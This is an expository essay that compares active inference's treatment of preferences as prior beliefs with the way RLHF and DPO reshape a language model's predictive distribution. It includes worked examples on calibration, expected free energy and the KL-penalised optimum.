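# Can one probability distribution hold both beliefs and preferences? Active inference and preference-tuned language models

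## Background: predictions, preferences and calibration

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Suppose a user asks a question with two plausible answers, and the model gives the first 70% and the second 30%. If the model has learned only from existing text, the 70% estimates how often text like this continues with the first answer. Its developers then train it further by showing people pairs of answers, recording which one each person prefers, and adjusting the model to make the preferred kind more probable. The two numbers still add up to 100%, but the larger one may still be a forecast, or may reflect how much raters like the answer, or some mixture of the two, and the number alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

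The two readings can conflict. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. Developers want a model to be aware of the misconception but not to assert it in half of its answers. A good forecast of what people write would give it a probability of about 50%, while a good assistant would give it a probability near zero. A single distribution cannot do both for the same question unless the prompt indicates which one the user wants.

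Neuroscience has an older version of this problem. Karl Friston and colleagues developed active inference, a theory of brain and behavior in which an animal's preferences are predictions that it makes true by acting. If the theory is right, one probability distribution might hold both what an agent expects and what it wants. Researchers can examine this idea in language models by measuring a model's predictions before and after preference training.

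### Scoring a prediction

A predictive distribution assigns probabilities to what will be observed next. A language model's observations are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole text, so Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat a model as a probability distribution over texts.

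The surprisal of an event is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to it, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An event with probability 70% has a surprisal of 0.51 bits, one with probability 30% has 1.74 bits, and a certain event has 0 bits. Active inference starts from the same quantity but calls it surprise. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) define it in *Active inference* as the negative log probability of an outcome.

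Average surprisal is a good training score. If the first answer follows 70% of the time, a model that predicts 70/30 has an average surprisal of 0.88 bits. One that predicts 90/10 averages 1.10 bits, because the second answer has a high surprisal when it occurs. Every other split also averages more than 0.88. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, cite the general result that the expected score is best only when the model reproduces the true distribution. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, and the property is the reason to read a text predictor's probabilities as forecasts.

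The extra 0.22 bits that the 90/10 model pays is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution and the model's. For distributions $P$ and $Q$,

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

which is zero only when the two are equal. The order matters. With 90/10 as $P$ and 70/30 as $Q$, the same formula gives 0.17 bits. Preference training uses the divergence in this second order, with the new model as $P$ and the model it started from as $Q$.

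### Calibration

Surprisal depends on how much a model can tell about the questions and on its calibration, which is how well its stated probabilities match its rate of success. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a calibrated model that makes 100 predictions at 80% confidence gets 80 of them right.

Researchers measure a language model's confidence in more than one way. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, pose multiple-choice questions, take the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A to D as its next token, and divide each by their sum. Other researchers ask the model to state its confidence as a number, for instance on the 0 to 100 scale that *Rescaling confidence* (2026) examines. These are different quantities, so a model could be calibrated in one but not the other.

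The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its share of the answers. Here are ten invented answers in two bins:

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
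| Lower confidence | 5 | 60% | 4 | 80% | 20 points | 10 points |
| Higher confidence | 5 | 90% | 3 | 60% | 30 points | 15 points |
| All | 10 | 75% | 7 | 70% | | **ECE: 25 points** |

In symbols, with $B_m$ for the answers in bin $m$ and $n$ for the number of answers in all,

$$ECE = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

The result depends on the bins. If all ten answers go into one bin, the ECE falls from 25 points to 5, because the underconfidence in one half cancels most of the overconfidence in the other. The problem remains in real tests, which use more bins and many more answers. *Rescaling confidence* reports that GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, shifts by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 bins, because the model's stated confidences cluster on a few numbers such as 90, 95 and 100. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy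 Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses bins with equal numbers of answers rather than equal widths, so that none is nearly empty. Small differences between ECEs from different papers therefore mean little. Comparing one model before and after training, with the same questions and bins, is more reliable.

ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) also reports a signed gap, average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive when the model is overconfident. In the table, this gap is +5 points.

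### From text predictor to assistant

The best-documented early example of preference training is InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built it at OpenAI from the language model GPT-3 and described it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Later methods vary the procedure, but its stages are still recognizable.

Developers first train a model to predict each next token in a very large body of text, mostly from the internet. Training rewards the model for putting high probability on the token that actually came next. The result is a base model. This training favors true statements only to the extent that people write them.

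The next step is instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write example replies to prompts, then trained GPT-3 on these demonstrations, which covered about 13,000 prompts. The score is still surprisal, so the probabilities are still forecasts, but now they forecast only what a contractor would write in reply.

The developers then train a second network, the reward model. Contractors ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt, and the reward model learned to score each reply so that the difference between two scores equals the log odds that a person prefers one reply to the other. A difference of about 0.85 (in natural logarithms) means a 70% chance. These scores are also forecasts, and training rewards their accuracy, but they predict the rater's preference rather than the answer to the user's question. Their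 accuracy is limited because the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

In the fourth stage the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability toward replies that score well. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the reply, $r$ for the score, $\pi$ for the model in training and $\pi_{ref}$ for the instruction-tuned model it started from, the goal is to maximize

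$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}).$$

The second term is the KL penalty. It grows as the model moves away from its starting point, and the number $\beta$ sets its strength. The whole procedure, from comparisons to reinforcement learning, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

There are two reasons for the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the reward model is accurate only for text similar to its training data. Korbak and colleagues add that the penalty would be needed even with a perfect reward model, because without it the optimal distribution puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text. The penalty changes the optimum to the starting distribution reweighted by reward, which they interpret as a Bayesian update of a prior.

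Neither term compares a probability with the actual outcome. Raters can still favor true replies, and Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to consider truthfulness. But raters comparing two replies see only the text, not whether the model gave the chosen one 55% or 95%, so they can't reward the better-calibrated number. Developers can add a term that does compare probabilities with outcomes. In one version of InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary text prediction back into the reinforcement learning to keep the model from getting worse on standard language tests.

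Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, pursues the same goal without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning stage. It takes pairs of replies in which people preferred one, and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other, measuring both against the starting model. It changes the model most on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. The trained model still defines a reward, which is, up to a constant for each prompt, $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of a reply's new probability to its old one. The same network, with one probability distribution, is therefore both the language model and the record of what people favor.

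RLHF and DPO are forms of preference fine-tuning. A post-trained model is a base model that has been through instruction tuning and preference fine-tuning. Some papers call it an "aligned" model.

### Preferences as predictions

In active inference, the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input, and it can remove a mismatch either by revising the prediction or by changing the world. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, gives an everyday example in an interview with Filan (2024), *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. A person predicts that they will be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds, but their hand is empty. They can either abandon the prediction or make it true by picking up the cup.

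A prediction can work as something like a goal only if contrary evidence does not easily change it. When a person's body temperature drops, they look for a sweater instead of coming to expect to be cold. The literature calls such predictions fixed priors. Kulveit thinks the term is unfortunate, since a prior is ordinarily a probability that is revised in light of evidence.

In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) specified good behavior by a probability distribution over desired states, without using reward, value or utility. Sajid and colleagues note that one can translate between the two vocabularies by reading a reward as the logarithm of a prior preference. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, call the distribution over desired states the preference distribution. Their agents use KL divergence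 to compare it with the states they expect a plan to lead to. The result is one part of expected free energy, the score active inference uses to rank plans.

Filan objected to Kulveit that beliefs and desires differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. When a belief doesn't match the world, the belief should change, whereas when a desire doesn't match the world, one tries to change the world. Kulveit replied that the same kind of inference can work for both, since the brain can infer where the muscles would most likely be, given that the hand will soon hold a cup. This explains how a prediction could produce a movement, but not which predictions should stay fixed and which should be revised when they don't match the world. That seems to be the difference between wanting and expecting.

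Several writers have connected active inference to language models. In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) liken training on text to perception and the model's output to action, since people read the output and act on it. They thought the models of the time mostly lacked a fast loop by which the consequences of that output came back as training. Korbak and colleagues describe active inference as related to their own account of RLHF. In the comments on Kulveit and Hadshar's (2023) blog post *Why Simulator AIs Want to Be Active Inference AIs*, one reader describes a model after RLHF as a predictor with an "induced" bias. The reader argues that any goal-directed active-inference agent needs an optimism bias, so that it predicts good futures and then acts them out.

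When a language model writes, the software draws each token from the same distribution that forecasts it. Raising the probability of a reply therefore makes the reply more frequent, so the forecast is self-fulfilling. This is harmless for the model's own words, but a higher probability doesn't change the facts they describe, such as whether a drug works.

### Three ways to fail

If preference training does damage the forecast, the damage could take any of three forms, and a model can have one without the others.

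One problem is lost calibration. For example, answers given with 90% confidence might be right only 70% of the time, regardless of topic. A user who knew this could correct for it by reading 90% as 70%.

ECE can also miss overconfidence in the answers people favor. Suppose raters like reassuring medical answers, and a model gives 200 answers, all at 70% confidence. Of the 100 reassuring answers, 60 are right, and of the 100 unwelcome ones, 80 are right. Overall, 140 of 200 are right, which is exactly 70%, so the ECE is zero. But the model is overconfident about good news and underconfident about bad news. Detecting this requires a test that sorts answers by how much people like them.

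The last is poorer prediction of the world, which calibration tests can miss. Xiao and colleagues describe a model that gives 25% to each of four options on every question. If the correct answers are spread evenly, the model is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which answer is correct. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) frames the risk as a trade-off between a world model, which predicts what comes next in arbitrary documents, and an agent model, which produces good replies. One can test for poorer prediction by measuring the model's surprisal on text that other people wrote, such as news stories published after the model was built.

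## How active inference writes preferences as prior beliefs

Active inference is the most developed attempt to represent an agent's preferences as predictions. Its proponents have stated this claim in much the same words since 2009, but the mathematics has changed. The early models use one set of expectations both to describe the world and to drive the agent, while the later ones add a second distribution for preferences, so only the early models could show that a single distribution can hold both beliefs and preferences.

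### A car that expects to reach the top

In their 2009 demonstration, Friston and colleagues used the mountain car problem, a standard test for learning algorithms. A car sits in a valley, and its engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill to a parking place at the top. The car has to reverse up the opposite slope first to gain momentum.

A reinforcement learning program would get a reward for reaching the top. Friston and colleagues instead built a training version of the valley, with extra forces that carried the car to the parking place. During training the agent could not act. On each of 16 trials a random push knocked the car away, and the agent learned from its sensations how cars move in this landscape. The researchers then removed the extra forces and let the agent act to reduce its prediction errors. The agent still expected the landscape to carry it to the top. Because the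 extra forces were gone, the engine had to supply the missing force, and the car reversed up the far slope and then climbed to the parking place.

The agent sensed its position and speed with little noise, but it was wrong about the forces, and its behavior depended on this error. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's model and the world need not agree, and write that "it is this discrepancy that action tries to conceal." When they added a gust of wind, the agent countered it without perceiving it. They also switched off further learning during the test, so the agent could not discover that the helpful forces were gone. Had it kept learning, it might have come to expect to be at the bottom of the valley.

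The false expectation also has to be confident. Confidence here means precision, the inverse of a prediction's variance. Friston and colleagues lowered the precision of the learned expectations in steps. At first the car rocked back and forth until it had more momentum than it needed. Then it hesitated at the bottom of the hill, and finally it stopped resisting gravity. In this model, an agent that becomes less sure of its expectations also becomes less motivated.

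Later work extended the idea from one car to decisions in general. *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* (2012) explains how prior beliefs can replace the cost functions of control theory. *Active inference and epistemic value* (Friston, Rigoli and colleagues, 2015) defines preferred outcomes as "simply outcomes one expects, a priori, to be realized through behavior." *Active Inference: A Process Theory* (Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2017) describes behavior as fulfilling "optimistic predictions." In their 2022 textbook, Parr, Pezzulo and Friston concede that replacing value with prior belief looks strange to anyone trained in reinforcement learning, where the two are separate.

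Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, quote the 2015 definition and the textbook, and argue that such statements blur two theories. The first explains action by optimistic priors, as in the mountain car, and the second scores plans against a list of preferred outcomes. The paper's title refers to the Humean view, named after David Hume, that a belief never moves anyone to act without a separate desire. Junker and colleagues think only the first theory conflicts with this view.

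### One prediction as belief and desire

Under the optimistic theory, everything in the mind is a prediction held with some precision. An agent moves by predicting a movement, which its reflexes then make true, as in Kulveit's example of the cup of tea. Similarly, a hungry agent keeps predicting a full stomach until it eats. Junker and colleagues point out that such an agent must be optimistic about its surroundings as well as its body, because expecting food means expecting to be in a place that has food. In a barren place, the agent must keep predicting food that isn't there.

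The philosopher Nicholas Shea made an earlier version of Filan's objection to Kulveit about direction of fit. In *Perception versus action* (2013), Shea accepts that perception and action may run the same computation, which reduces prediction error, but argues that they still differ deeply because only action holds the expectation fixed. Shea also uses this to explain why a creature that minimizes prediction error doesn't stay in a dark room. For example, low blood sugar produces an error that only eating can remove.

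Shea adds that the shared principle does not determine which expectations stay fixed. Goals and beliefs might differ by degree, with many states in between. Even then, some states would work more as goals than others, so the theory would not have eliminated goals.

Active inference usually uses precision to explain how a prediction can act as a desire. A high-precision prediction resists evidence and produces action, while a low-precision one is revised to fit the evidence. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, reply that precision is zero-sum. More weight on a prediction means less weight on the evidence that could correct it, so a prediction that works as a desire can't also work as a belief that responds to evidence. In their example, a person's hand hangs by their side while they want it to hold a mug, and a single state cannot represent both the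 actual and the desired position.

Suppose the hand is at 0 cm, the mug is at 40 cm, and the brain predicts that the hand is already at the mug. The brain estimates the hand's position as a weighted average of this prediction and the sensory evidence. If the prediction gets 90% of the weight, the estimate is 36 cm. The 36 cm gap between the estimate and the sensed position can drive the arm, but it is also the brain's error about where the hand is. If the evidence gets 90%, the estimate is 4 cm, which is nearly right, but the small gap pushes the arm only weakly toward the mug.

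In active inference, the brain handles this problem by giving less weight to its sensations while it moves, and it perceives the result once the prediction has come true. Yon and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with reaching experiments, in which people use vision to correct a reach mid-movement when it is unexpectedly disturbed. To do so, they must perceive where the hand is while they are still trying to move it.

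A defender could answer that the false prediction sits low in the nervous system, close to the muscles, while an accurate estimate exists higher up. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels may not distinguish beliefs from desires, but they reject the claim that no level does. Their view seems right, and it means the defense works only if the brain has two states, one accurate and one inaccurate.

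They also point out that some people with a drug addiction expect no pleasure from the drug but still feel a strong compulsion to take it, and that some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel urges to perform actions they believe have no effect. In both cases, people's urges don't match their expectations. An account with separate beliefs and desires describes this mismatch more directly than the optimistic theory does. The cases don't refute that theory, though, since a theorist could posit one prediction about pleasure and another about taking the drug.

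The philosopher Colin Klein raised a different problem, about learning, and Junker and colleagues set it out in detail. Suppose a person drinks because of the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water." The prediction must resist revision to produce drinking. Otherwise a long thirst with no water would count as evidence against it, and the person would come to expect thirst instead of looking for a drink. If the person then learns that the water is contaminated, the prediction should change at once, but it worked as a motive only because it resisted evidence.

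The prediction could be amended to "unless the water is contaminated, when I am thirsty, I drink water," but it would need another clause for each of the endless circumstances in which a person should stop wanting something. Klein thinks it implausible that animals come equipped with such lists. The problem is easier if desires are separate from beliefs, because the person can change one preference, ranking bottled drinks above tap water, and keep the same beliefs about thirst, taps and shops. Klein builds here on David Lewis's remark that any values can go with any credences (degrees of belief).

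The philosopher Andy Clark defends the single-state view in *Beyond desire?* (2019). He holds that desires emerge as webs of prior beliefs, and that one construct plays the role of both belief and desire. Junker and colleagues read this construct as a counterfactual prediction about what a person would observe after acting in a certain way. Such predictions are like beliefs because they describe an action's consequences, and like desires because they can bring those consequences about. How strongly they motivate action depends on their precision.

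This answers part of the objection about the hand. "If I reach out, I will feel the mug" can be true while the hand is at the person's side. But "if I swing my arm, I will knock the mug over" can be just as true and certain, and most people don't act on it. If the higher precision of the first prediction explains the choice, then precision measures how much the person wants the outcome as well as how reliable the prediction is. Junker and colleagues have a related worry that if an agent can adjust precision to suit its purposes, the theory assumes the motivation it is meant to explain. They also raise the case of a person facing two equally attractive and equally certain options, such as two holiday destinations. If the theory can appeal only to predictions, and these are equally precise, it has no obvious way to explain how the person chooses.

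### Scoring plans by expected free energy

Junker and colleagues say the second theory starts with the 2015 paper on epistemic value. The agent now considers several plans, called policies, and predicts what it would observe under each one. It then compares each prediction with the observations it prefers.

Champion, Bowman and colleagues, in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, use a notation that keeps the parts visible. $F(o \mid a)$ is the forecast distribution, the probability of each observation $o$ if the agent follows plan $a$. $T(o)$ is the target distribution, the one earlier called the preference distribution. The letter $s$ stands for hidden states, facts about the world that the agent can only infer from what it observes. The expected free energy of a plan is

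$$G(a) = \underbrace{D_{KL}\bigl(F(o \mid a)\,\|\,T(o)\bigr)}_{\text{risk}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{F(s \mid a)}\bigl[H(F(o \mid s))\bigr]}_{\text{ambiguity}}.$$

Risk is the KL divergence of the forecast from the target, which is zero when the agent expects exactly the observations it prefers. Ambiguity is based on entropy, $H$, which is average surprisal. Ambiguity is high when a plan leads to states in which the agent can't tell what it will observe, such as a room with a flickering light. The agent favors plans with low scores. In the version of Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, the prior probability of a plan is proportional to $e^{-\gamma G(a)}$, where $\gamma$ is the agent's confidence in its plans.

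The same score can also be split into two other terms, so that $G$ is low when the expected value of $\log T(o)$ and the expected information gain about hidden states are high. Friston and colleagues therefore describe minimizing expected free energy as maximizing expected utility plus information gain, with prior preferences supplying the utility. In this form, the theory is close to ordinary decision theory, except that the agent also values information for its own sake.

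The standard models store these quantities in separate arrays of numbers:

| Array | Contents | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Probability of each observation in each hidden state | The agent counts what it observes in each state |
| B | Probability of each next state, given the present state and the action | The agent counts transitions |
| D | Probability of each starting state | The agent counts how its trials begin |
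| C | Preferred observations, the source of $T(o)$ | Usually the designer sets it and nothing changes it |

Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues give learning rules for A, B and D and none for the preferences, which they label U instead of C.

Junker and colleagues illustrate the separation with an agent that prefers to see red but lives in a blue world. As it explores, it sees only blue, and A comes to contain the correct belief that every place looks blue, while C still contains a preference for red. Junker and colleagues consider the agent Humean because what it believes differs from what it wants.

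Suppose that C puts 90% on red and 10% on blue, and that A now gives blue a probability of 99% everywhere. Every plan then has a risk of about 3.2 bits, so the agent has no reason based on color to prefer one plan to another. Then it learns of a door behind which half the walls are red. Going through the door has a risk of only 0.74 bits, so the agent does so. At no point has its preference for red raised its forecast of red.

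If an agent used a single probability of seeing red as both its forecast and its preference, no value would work well. At 1%, the forecast would be right, but the agent would have no reason to go to the door. At 90%, it would look for red, but it would also expect to see red at almost every blue wall it reached.

The same split appears in a complete model, the simulated rat of Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues. The rat starts at the center of a T-shaped maze with food in either the left or the right arm, and a cue in the lower arm shows which one. The rat has two moves and can't leave the left or right arm once it has entered, so the best plan is to look at the cue first. The arrays A and B hold accurate beliefs about the maze, including that the correct arm gives food 98% of the time. The preferences give food a utility of 3, a neutral outcome 0 and an empty arm −3. Utilities are treated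 as log probabilities, so Friston and colleagues describe the rat as expecting food about 20 ($e^3$) times more than a neutral outcome. By the same arithmetic, it "expects" food about 400 ($e^6$) times more than an empty arm.

A rat that doesn't know which arm holds the food would expect a guess to succeed about half the time. The model thus contains two very different probabilities for finding food, this forecast and the prior that encodes the rat's preference. The rat behaves sensibly because it uses each for a different purpose. It consults the cue first for about 20 trials, then starts going directly to the food, which has by then been on the same side for a long time. An unexpected null outcome on trial 12 makes the rat less certain which plan it is pursuing but doesn't change its preference for food.

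Parr, Pezzulo and Friston would still call the preferences beliefs. Junker and colleagues answer that "belief" in Bayesian statistics means any probability distribution over states, and that a belief in this sense has no direction of fit by itself. Its direction of fit depends on how the rest of the system uses the distribution. The system uses C as a benchmark for choosing plans and doesn't revise it in response to evidence about the world, which is how desires are supposed to work. According to Junker and colleagues, in 2022 Smith and colleagues similarly identified terms within expected free energy that function as desires. Yon and colleagues had also thought that models with separate predictions about the world and about possible actions might restore the distinction between beliefs and desires, and said they would welcome it. They added that this would only partly fulfil the hope of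 explaining everything by one principle.

Storing beliefs and preferences separately is not enough to keep them distinct, however. Junker and colleagues discuss simulations by Sajid and colleagues in which the agent learns C by counting outcomes, with the same kind of rule it uses for A. Such an agent comes to prefer whatever it meets most often, so if it runs into obstacles more often than the goal, it learns to seek obstacles. Junker and colleagues compare it to a traveler who orders at random in a village's only restaurant and happens to eat spaghetti slightly more often than anything else. The traveler concludes that spaghetti must be their favorite, orders it from then on, and ends up both liking and expecting it every evening. If the same evidence and the same rule update both distributions, they tend to converge, even though the program keeps them in different arrays. The agent needs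 information about value that differs from its information about frequency, such as how the food tastes.

### Two distributions called P(o)

Although the models have had separate preferences since 2015, many papers still equate them with predictions, partly because of notation. Champion and colleagues explain that the literature originally wrote preferences as $P(o;C)$, the probability of an observation under the preference parameters $C$. Some authors then dropped the $C$ and wrote $P(o)$. But $P(o)$ is also the usual symbol for the marginal likelihood, the total probability that the agent's model of the world gives to an observation across all hidden states. The same symbol then stood for both how likely the agent thinks an observation is and how strongly the agent prefers it.

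Some authors took the identity between preferences and prior beliefs literally. Champion and colleagues quote a 2019 paper by Parr and Friston that likens the agent to a "crooked scientist" who designs experiments to confirm what they already believe. The paper also equates the preference with the model's evidence, also called the marginal likelihood. Champion and colleagues give a short proof that this equation leads to a problem.

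Write $F(s)$ for how probable the agent thinks each hidden state is, and $T(s)$ for how much it prefers each state. Assume first that wanting and expecting agree about what each state looks like, so that $T(o \mid s) = F(o \mid s)$. This is harmless, since a preference for being at home doesn't change what home looks like. Now assume also that they agree about what each observation reveals, so that $T(s \mid o) = F(s \mid o)$. By Bayes' theorem, the second assumption means that

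$$\frac{F(o \mid s)\,F(s)}{F(o)} = \frac{F(o \mid s)\,T(s)}{T(o)}, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad F(s) = \frac{F(o)}{T(o)}\,T(s).$$

For any given observation, the ratio $F(o)/T(o)$ is the same for every state. Since $F(s)$ and $T(s)$ each sum to one over all states, this ratio must be 1, and the two distributions are equal. The agent can then prefer states only in the proportions in which it already expects them. The authors say the theory "folds in on itself." They find the second assumption only in older presentations, and note that the 2022 textbook avoids it.

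The first assumption remains in current versions, so preferences are not entirely independent of beliefs. Champion and colleagues give an example with two states and two observations. The agent sees the first observation 60% of the time in the first state and 40% of the time in the second. Suppose it would like to see the first observation 80% of the time. Even if the agent were always in the first state, it would see that observation only 60% of the time. Solving for the matching preferences over states gives 2 for the first and −1 for the second, which cannot be probabilities. The agent's preference for the first observation must be between 40% and 60% to be consistent with its beliefs about how often each state produces that observation.

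The restriction applies when a model uses preferences over both states and observations. Champion and colleagues stress that many programs use just one kind and work without trouble. They also found no rigorous derivation of the formula for $G$ given above. A derivation exists for a variant that measures risk over states, but that variant doesn't yield all the other forms of expected free energy. This gap in the theory's foundations does not affect the point that forecast and target are different distributions.

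### Matching a preference or maximizing it

Writing a preference as a probability distribution raises a question that doesn't arise with a reward. If the distribution gives red a probability of 90%, does the agent want red as often as possible or nine times in ten? In *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, Gottwald and Braun (2020) ask whether an agent should match its desired distribution or need only choose actions whose outcomes have a high probability under it.

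They compare an action whose outcome is certain with one whose outcome is random. The table applies this comparison to the 90% preference for red, using invented plans. The last column gives the expected logarithm of the target probability, which an agent would maximize if it treated the target only as a record of utilities.

| Plan | Risk (bits) | Ambiguity (bits) | Expected free energy (lower is better) | Expected log preference (higher is better) |
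|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red for certain | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Red 90% of the time; each hidden state has a fixed color | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.47 |
| Red 90% of the time; the color flickers at random within a state | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | −0.47 |

An agent that maximizes expected log preference chooses certain red. An agent that looks only at risk prefers either 90% plan, because both match the target exactly and certain red overshoots it. An agent that minimizes expected free energy ranks the second plan above certain red and the third below it, although both plans lead to red equally often. In the second plan, the agent can infer its hidden state from the color, and the score rewards this information, whereas in the third the variation is just noise. Gottwald and Braun point out more generally that an agent's choice can reverse with the source of the randomness, even when its forecast of the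 outcome is the same.

A person may reasonably want a varied diet in roughly fixed proportions, but a patient wants a medicine to work every time, even if the target distribution gives failure a probability of one in ten. Before choosing the numbers in C, the designer has to know whether the algorithm will try to match them as proportions.

Gottwald and Braun also examine the two main methods active inference uses to combine the agent's model of the world with its desired distribution, and find that neither follows from first principles. The first multiplies the model by the desired distribution. This is a special case of control as inference, an older machine learning approach that assumes success and infers the actions that led to it. The second, more popular method leaves the forecast of outcomes unchanged and uses expected free energy to make some actions more probable than others. But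 expected free energy depends on the agent's current beliefs about states, so in practice programs minimize one free energy to form beliefs and another to choose actions. Gottwald and Braun conclude that perception and action are not a single process of inference, although that unity was the theory's original appeal.

### How many distributions the mathematics uses

The version of active inference that can plan has two distributions over the same observations. One is a forecast, which should change with evidence, and the other is a target, which should not. Comparing the two produces a third distribution, over plans. The calculations also use other distributions, such as the agent's beliefs before and after an observation, but those are all beliefs. Preferences are prior beliefs here only in the sense that a probability distribution encodes them.

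Forecast and target can still coincide. Champion and colleagues discuss recent work by Friston and colleagues in which the target describes the steady state that a system settles into. Once the system has settled, what it usually observes may be what it prefers, much as a healthy animal in a good habitat is mostly at the temperature it needs. But the two differ whenever the system is away from that state, which is when it has a reason to act.

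The optimistic version uses one set of expectations for both beliefs and preferences. This worked in the mountain car task because the researchers chose what the agent would expect, stopped it from learning otherwise, and gave it an engine strong enough to make up for the error. Without such an engine, an agent of this kind would still hold the false expectation but couldn't make up for the error.

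## What preference fine-tuning does to a predictive distribution

One of the two methods that Gottwald and Braun examine multiplies an agent's model of the world by its desired distribution. Preference fine-tuning changes a language model in a very similar way. If training with a KL penalty fully optimized its objective, each reply's new probability would be its old probability times a factor that grows with its reward. We can therefore calculate how fine-tuning would change a forecast in this ideal case.

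### The optimum of a reward with a KL penalty

Take a single prompt. Let $y$ stand for a reply, $r(y)$ for its reward and $\pi_0$ for the model at the start of training (written $\pi_{ref}$ earlier). With natural logarithms, the goal of RLHF is to maximize

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

Both sums weight each reply by $\pi(y)$, so they combine into one:

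$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominators added up to 1. Dividing them by their total, $Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, turns them into a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

Training cannot change $Z$, which depends only on the starting model, the reward and $\beta$. The divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. Dymetman (2026) gives this proof in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* for any positive $\beta$ and any reward with an upper limit.

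The divergence from $\pi^*$ has the same form as risk in expected free energy. But the target in active inference contains only preferences, while $\pi^*$ combines the model's predictions from before fine-tuning with the reward.

Comparing two replies $a$ and $b$ removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)} \; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}.$$

The new odds are the old odds times a factor that depends only on the difference in reward and on $\beta$.

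### Two worked examples

Suppose the starting model gives two answers probabilities of 70% and 30%, and is well calibrated, so that the first answer is right 70% of the time. Raters prefer the second answer, giving it a reward of 1 and the first a reward of 0. With $\beta = 1$, the second answer's weight becomes $0.3 \times e \approx 0.82$, while the first's stays at 0.7. Dividing by the total gives the second answer a probability of about 54%.

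This is the best compromise between reward and penalty. It scores 0.42 on the objective, compared with 0.30 for leaving the model unchanged and −0.20 for always giving the second answer. The calculation does not depend on which answer is true.

In the other example, the reward does depend on the truth. Each answer's reward equals its chance of being correct, 0.7 for the first and 0.3 for the second. If a grader gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the scores would average to these rewards over many questions the model can't tell apart. With $\beta = 0.1$, the 0.4 difference in reward multiplies the first answer's odds by $e^4$, or about 55. Its probability rises from 70% to about 99%, though it is still right only 70% of the time. So fine-tuning a calibrated model on an accurate reward can make it overconfident by 29 points.

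The result depends heavily on $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Second answer, if only it earns a reward of 1 (30% before training) | First answer, if rewards equal the chance of being correct (70% before training) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 71% |
| 1 | 54% | 78% |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 99% |

The facts and the rewards are the same in every row, but in the first example the second answer becomes more probable than the first once $\beta$ falls below about 1.18. A developer might choose $\beta$ to keep training stable or to stop the model from exploiting a flawed reward model, and neither reason depends on how likely an answer is to be true.

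### When the result is a sound belief

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' theorem, with the starting model as the prior, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ as the likelihood of some evidence, and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. They define the evidence using a yes-or-no variable, optimality, whose probability of being yes for a given text is $e^{r(y)}$. This requires that the reward never be positive, which is a minor restriction because subtracting a constant from every reward leaves $\pi^*$ unchanged.

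In their example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With $\beta = 1$, $\pi^*$ is the distribution of the starting model's texts given that they are inoffensive. Drawing texts from the starting model and keeping each with probability equal to its chance of being inoffensive would give the same distribution without any training.

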